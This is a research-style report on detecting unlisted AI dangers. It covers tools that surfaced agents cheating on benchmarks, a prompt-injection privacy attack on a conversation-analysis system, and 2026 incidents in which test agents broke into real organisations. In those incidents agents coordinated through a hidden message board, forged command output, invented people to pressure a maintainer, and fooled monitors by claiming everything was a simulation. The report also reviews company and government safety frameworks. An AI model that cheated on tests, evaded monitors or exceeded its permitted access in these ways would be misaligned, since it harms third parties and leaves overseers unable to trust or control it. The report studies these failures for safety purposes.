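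1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It leaves out the names of files and programs, so the same action in two software projects gets nearly the same summary.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and software uses these lists to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
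3. The software estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and compares the groups.
4. The map shows in red where one group has more actions than the others. A person clicks on points there, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

The comparison in the third step is a subtraction. For group $g$ at a place $p$ on the map,

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p),$$

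where $f_g$ is the density of that group's actions and $K$ is the number of groups. A positive value means that the group acts in this way more than the others do on average.

The tool's best find was in Commit0, a test that removes code from a software project and has an agent write it again. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, spent unusually many actions looking through old versions of the project. The test had left those versions accessible, so the model could copy the missing code instead of writing it. After the test's maintainers fixed the flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. Nobody had known about the flaw, and the tool found it without starting from a list of things to look for.

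Zhong and colleagues also tried the tool on two tests where people already knew how agents cheated. The tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution. In SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder could look up future repairs to the software it had to fix. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Same, without comparing groups | Random order |
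|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, starting with the most crowded parts of the map worked nearly as well.

The figures come from a calculation, not from watching reviewers at work. The researchers wrote rules to recognise the cheating once they knew what it was, and they counted only actions from the group that contained it. Someone who didn't know which model to suspect would have to read a few actions from each, and would also have to see what was wrong with the right one. (In the researchers' own investigations, each discovery took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.)

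A reviewer can easily miss a problem even when looking at the action that reveals it. Zhong and colleagues gave a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, a record of an agent searching a project's history for the answer to a SWE-bench task. The judge's output described the search as "a routine investigation step". The judge identified the problem only after the researchers gave it the issue report, which in effect showed it what to look for.

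Examples don't always help a judge model either. Six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope made two weaker judges somewhat better at catching cheating on ImpossibleBench. But GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, caught 86% of the cheating without the examples, at a false alarm rate of 5%, and only 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks. Petri's summaries seem to have had a similar effect on the agent in AuditBench.

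Hodoscope is less useful when every group misbehaves equally often, and a behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. It also found only cheating on tests, which reflects propensity, and no hazardous knowledge. An agent that has such knowledge but never uses it takes no unusual action, so the map would not reveal the knowledge.

### Patterns in conversations with users

Records of ordinary use are much larger and more private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic searches conversations with its model Claude without having people read them all. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, another model gives each group a title and description, and analysts browse the groups from broad topics down to narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476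 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

In one large group of conversations, many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic then banned. Through Clio, staff also found accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

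Anthropic also used the groups to check its automatic safety filters. The filters flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

These discoveries did not require a list of suspicious topics, but they were mostly of familiar misuse that Anthropic's rules already covered. The company also ran Clio to look for unknown risks, once after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024 and again before that year's US elections. Both searches led it to act against some accounts. Most of the activity it removed in the election search was ordinary campaigning. Tamkin and colleagues report no dangerous capability found this way.

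Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it finds only patterns across many conversations. For the worst dangers, a single case is what matters. The search also excludes some customers' conversations, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts don't let Anthropic keep their data.

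Protecting privacy makes rare behaviour even harder to find. In general research, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and any description that still contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both protections and lets staff trace results to individual accounts, but it restricts access to a small number of people, so outsiders cannot use this more sensitive search.

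*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that several providers besides Anthropic now have systems for analysing their users' chats. Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", and in August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers study how people use Claude. Auditors it brought in could not identify any user. But Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio, filled it partly with invented medical conversations, and inserted messages that made it reveal what it should have hidden. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and were almost never wrong when they did.

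On the real system, an attacker might have to insert millions of conversations, which may be impractical. Annamalai and colleagues don't think it is safe to rely on this. If they are right, developers have a good reason not to let many outsiders search their records, even though more searchers would probably notice more.

### Cyber skills that nobody trained for

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skills followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

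In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023, but the strength of those skills still came as a surprise. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

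Anthropic's staff noticed the jump before release, using tests they had built for the purpose. This is how fixed tests should work, but Mythos Preview did so well on most of them that they could no longer measure much. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it look for undiscovered flaws in real software. Such a search has no answer key, but for the flaws they concentrated on, software can reliably confirm whether each one is real. Few other dangerous skills can be checked this reliably. If general improvements had produced an equally large jump in a skill that nobody was testing, no score would have shown it.

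### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a listed skill led to harm in an unexpected way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the first signs had appeared two months earlier.

In May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during training began using a shared software service as a message board. One agent reached the internet without OpenAI's permission. A team at the company saw some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused the service to fail, but the leaders who dealt with the failure did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and restarted the cyber tests, and the agents soon set up a new board.

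*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used a new board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, but according to Fortune (2026), it did not know who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity, which they connected to Hugging Face the next day. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. An outside investigator who wrote about the case on the blog Planned Obsolescence was also surprised by it.

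Of these cases, the cooperation between agents probably comes closest to a danger that nobody had listed, but its source was familiar. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes the habit spread to agents that had no permission to cooperate.

OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has used what it learnt from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a system that would catch the same incident again might still miss an unfamiliar one.

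### Old test runs, searched again

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model taking a cybersecurity test had broken into a real organisation's systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

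In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among runs that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Chemists do much the same when they check stored measurements for a newly discovered pollutant. Anthropic's search was valuable, but it was closer to suspect screening than to non-target screening, because Anthropic knew by then what sort of event it was looking for. Both stages could have missed a quite different surprise in the same transcripts.

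In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two faults in the models: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had described milder forms of both in earlier models, so the faults were not new, but they were unexpectedly severe. The situation was also new, because Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and its audits before release had given no warning.

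Monitoring might not have caught the worst case either. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

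### Actions against real people

The UK institute found its own incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

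AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not expect them to use that access against real people, and says they did so "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Researchers had already listed this kind of deception as a largely theoretical danger, so this was another known danger that appeared in an unexpected way.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

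In the incidents at all three organisations, some agents faced tasks that were extremely hard or that they could not solve by permitted means. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution was possible within the rules. Such tasks can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since other agents in the exercise misbehaved when they had everything they needed. But the incidents gave testers something specific to try on later models, and Anthropic has since added an unsolvable exercise to its tests.

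### Why incidents don't give a rate

An incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. The first probably includes many runs that gave the model no occasion to misbehave, and the second includes only runs made to resemble the incident. Nobody knows how often people put agents in such situations, so nobody can work out the real rate.

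AISI comes closest to a proper count of how often agents take unsanctioned actions. It found such actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The developers' cyber safeguards were also switched off.

Records contain only what models did, so an ability that nobody has used doesn't appear in them. The incidents of 2026 all involved hacking, but this may be only because hacking tests are where developers most often give models powerful tools, remove their safeguards and tell them to attack something. The incidents therefore don't show that hacking is the only serious danger.

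The records can also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case, agents had deliberately made a command's output look different from what it was. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, but more careful forgeries would be harder to count.

A search that begins with an incident can find a cause nobody had guessed, as effect-directed analysis can in chemistry, but something has to go wrong first. Hugging Face lost only limited private data, and AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. But the first incident involving a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, and slow or hidden harm might go unnoticed.

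### Models that recognise tests

If models behave differently when they think they are in a test, neither tests nor incidents during tests are a reliable guide to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 owed some of its good results to recognising tests. The 2026 incidents suggest that tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, then did things that would have been harmless in one.

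It is hard to say whether Mythos 5 believed this. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' explanation that they had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that conclusion in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

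Training may have contributed, because many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and a model might learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was fake, and the websites were in fact fake.

The same problem affects the tests that Anthropic built in response. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs of the simulated Mythos 5 case, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. The models may have noticed, for example, that another model had written the messages meant to come from people.

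Some of OpenAI's agents read public descriptions of how the test was graded and concluded that a correct answer would not count if they had got it by cheating. Most already had the answer, but many kept attacking Hugging Face to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

The set-up of a test can greatly change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the systems around it while taking the same hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. Results from a model tested without them may therefore greatly overstate what would happen in the product, though they may be a fair guide to what happens inside the company.

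Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see what it said.

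## What companies' and governments' rules say about dangers not on their lists

AI companies publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California now requires the largest developers to have one, and the European Union expects something similar. The frameworks differ in what a company has to do about a danger not on its list.

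### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's first framework, issued in December 2023, made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of its five elements (OpenAI, 2023). The framework tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI said this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual process to identify new categories.

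OpenAI also gave a reason for thinking that a short list might be enough. It had tried to choose a minimal set of "tripwires", so that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would involve at least one listed capability. If every catastrophe required a listed capability, the tests would detect that capability even if nobody had foreseen the disaster. But OpenAI could check the list only against disasters it had thought of.

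OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for watching for unknown unknowns and proposing new risk categories, though any other team could propose one too. A proposal had to include wording for the category and the evidence for and against it. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Urgent risks had a fast track.

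This is a reasonable way to add a danger once someone has noticed it, but the framework was much vaguer about how anyone would notice. It mentioned following new research and monitoring misuse. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests for listed dangers whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and to have outsiders audit the results. It made neither promise about searching for unlisted dangers, and no rule required a search before each release.

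### A contest for new dangers

The most concrete result of this work was the Preparedness Challenge, a public contest that OpenAI launched in October 2023. OpenAI asked entrants for unusual but plausible ways in which people could misuse advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, and offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage.

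It published nine of the winning ideas, including setting off a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medicine doses, piecing together classified information, and finding targets for blackmail. Some of the others, such as ransomware attacks, were familiar crimes that AI might make easier.

OpenAI reported that the contest had revealed new types of risk. It may have, but roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, which was already on OpenAI's list. The ideas were also about what people might do with a model, so someone would still have to turn them into tests of what a model can do. None of the nine ideas became a category of its own in the next framework.

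### Five conditions for joining the list

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 revision, the search for unknown unknowns is no longer a separate element. A "holistic risk assessment" replaces it, drawing on OpenAI's own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry groups and government. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

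- **Plausible:** someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
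- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it.

The first two conditions exclude a danger that nobody understands yet. That makes sense for a list meant to trigger tests and safeguards, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it means a company can add a danger to the list only after someone has found it by other means. The fifth condition also excludes slow harms that society could still repair.

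OpenAI created a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet the conditions, and it works to develop threat models and tests for them. The list includes sandbagging and long-range autonomy, which covers a model carrying out something like a cyberattack without a human directing it. Something close to this happened at Hugging Face fifteen months later, so OpenAI had listed much of the danger in advance, but only as a subject for further study.

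The revision left three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion was on neither list, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached the "medium" level for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would handle persuasion by limiting political uses of its products and investigating misuse. The company judged that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm.

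### Persuasion returns under another name

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. This last category restores much of the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI probably restored it because the EU's code of practice lists the same four risks. Nothing suggests that a search had turned up new evidence.

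OpenAI has so far set no capability tiers for manipulation, the new entry on its list, though it set three for each of the other risks. It believes that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dangers | Cyber, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
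| Who may propose a change | Any team, with evidence for and against | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes after reviewing research | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers |
| When OpenAI reviews the list | Continually, with a monthly report | Periodically, or on significant new information | At least every 12 months, and as needed |
| Provision for unlisted dangers | A standing search for "unknown unknowns" | General risk assessment and a second list for research | "Structured processes" to identify risks |

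OpenAI's 2026 document does not mention unknown unknowns. It covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves out anything nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. OpenAI now has to publish material changes within 30 days and give its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when the list of risks changes.

OpenAI also says in this document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This precaution guards against tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, but it works only for capabilities that have a threshold.

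### Rules under revision

When OpenAI (2026) announced the 2026 document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concluded in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

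The firmest commitment that came with the announcement was to monitoring. OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This uses about 20% more computing. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on all its most capable models. This monitoring might catch a danger that nobody had tested for, provided it resembles what the classifiers were trained to flag.

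OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying its existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the top level for cyber capability. OpenAI seems not to have published a replacement framework by early December.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI now looks for unlisted dangers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. Those subjects are the three tracked categories, so a danger outside them would presumably fall to the head of safety, who also oversees work on the listed ones.

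### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied safeguards to capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By October 2024 the policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and a separate list of capabilities to investigate, which included cyber operations. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them.

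Anthropic (2026) replaced this version in February, saying it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and the old safety levels now appear in an appendix. It also sets rules for external review of the reports, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get.

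An outside reviewer can more easily object that a danger is missing from a written report on a model's risks than from a table of test scores. Whether this helps will depend on how much reviewers see and whether Anthropic asks them to look beyond the risks it chose to discuss. The company has already done some open-ended searches before release, such as the comparisons of models' internal features in its 2025 system cards, but those searches did not reveal beforehand the recklessness behind its 2026 incidents.

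Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In announcing that version, Google DeepMind (2025) described an assessment that includes "systematic risk identification", and the current version, 3.1, has a section on that step.

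Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, mainly adds a lower tier called Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. The company should therefore react sooner to a listed danger that grows faster than expected, but the new tier doesn't cover dangers outside the chosen domains.

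### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

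Every signatory to the code must assess the four named risks. It must also draw up a wider list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In drawing up this list, it must consider, among other things, what is known about similar models and any serious incidents. It then examines each risk on the list and decides which are systemic.

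The code also calls for open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring an open search. But the testing is part of evaluating a systemic risk the company has already identified, so a company could test freely within cyber offence, for example, and never look outside the four named risks.

OpenAI's 2026 framework, which is also its public summary for the code, suggests that the open part has had little effect so far. The framework lists only the four named risks. OpenAI may have considered and rejected others, but the summary doesn't mention any.

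METR (2025) published a sample framework with example wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the code and partly on California's law. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore complete every expected section, including the one on risk identification, without searching very hard for risks.

### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

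The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
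- without such oversight, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law sets a far lower threshold for harm than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but it covers fewer routes to that harm. One winner of the Preparedness Challenge raised the possibility of someone deliberately setting off a financial crisis, which could cost far more than $1 billion. California's definition would cover this only if the model contributed in one of the four listed ways. The fourth is broad enough to cover many unexpected cases in which a model acts against instructions. But the definition would usually exclude an unfamiliar kind of harm that a person causes using a model that follows instructions.

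The duty to report incidents could still bring unexpected dangers to light, though only after something has gone wrong.

### A short list or a duty to search

One argument for a short list is that specialists need a long time to build good tests for even one area. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to "go deep" in a few areas. A list is also easier to enforce. If a company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and to add safeguards above a certain score, an auditor can ask for the score. When OpenAI shortened its list in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns about the changes.

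A duty to look for unknown dangers is much harder to check than a duty to test for listed ones. A company that finds nothing may have searched well or hardly at all, and its report could look the same either way. A company could also satisfy a loosely worded duty with a literature review or a contest. Regulators who punished companies for missing dangers would be judging with hindsight. Some companies would stop looking if they were punished for what they found.

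The opposing argument is that lists reflect what people already know how to measure and what the law happens to name. Persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back within about a year, and neither change depended on a discovery about what models could do. Long-range autonomy was still a research topic when it became a real problem. A company that tests only for listed dangers also has no one responsible for noticing others. OpenAI's 2023 framework at least gave that job to a team.

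The difficulty of checking is a strong objection to a legal duty with penalties, but a weaker one to a company's own commitment or to a rule requiring it to describe its search. OpenAI could have kept its standing search when it added the new conditions in 2025, because those conditions determine how a danger is treated after someone has found it.

OpenAI's published rules, the European code and California's law set no standard for adequate coverage. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest by committing to evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but it gives no figures, and the phrase refers to detecting whether a model has crossed a threshold in a listed category. The code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", so a poor search for unlisted dangers may comply if every developer's methods are poor. Chemists have no agreed threshold for coverage either, but under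 their guidance, laboratories should consider which compounds a method would miss. OpenAI's frameworks contain no similar request to state which kinds of danger its tests could not have detected.
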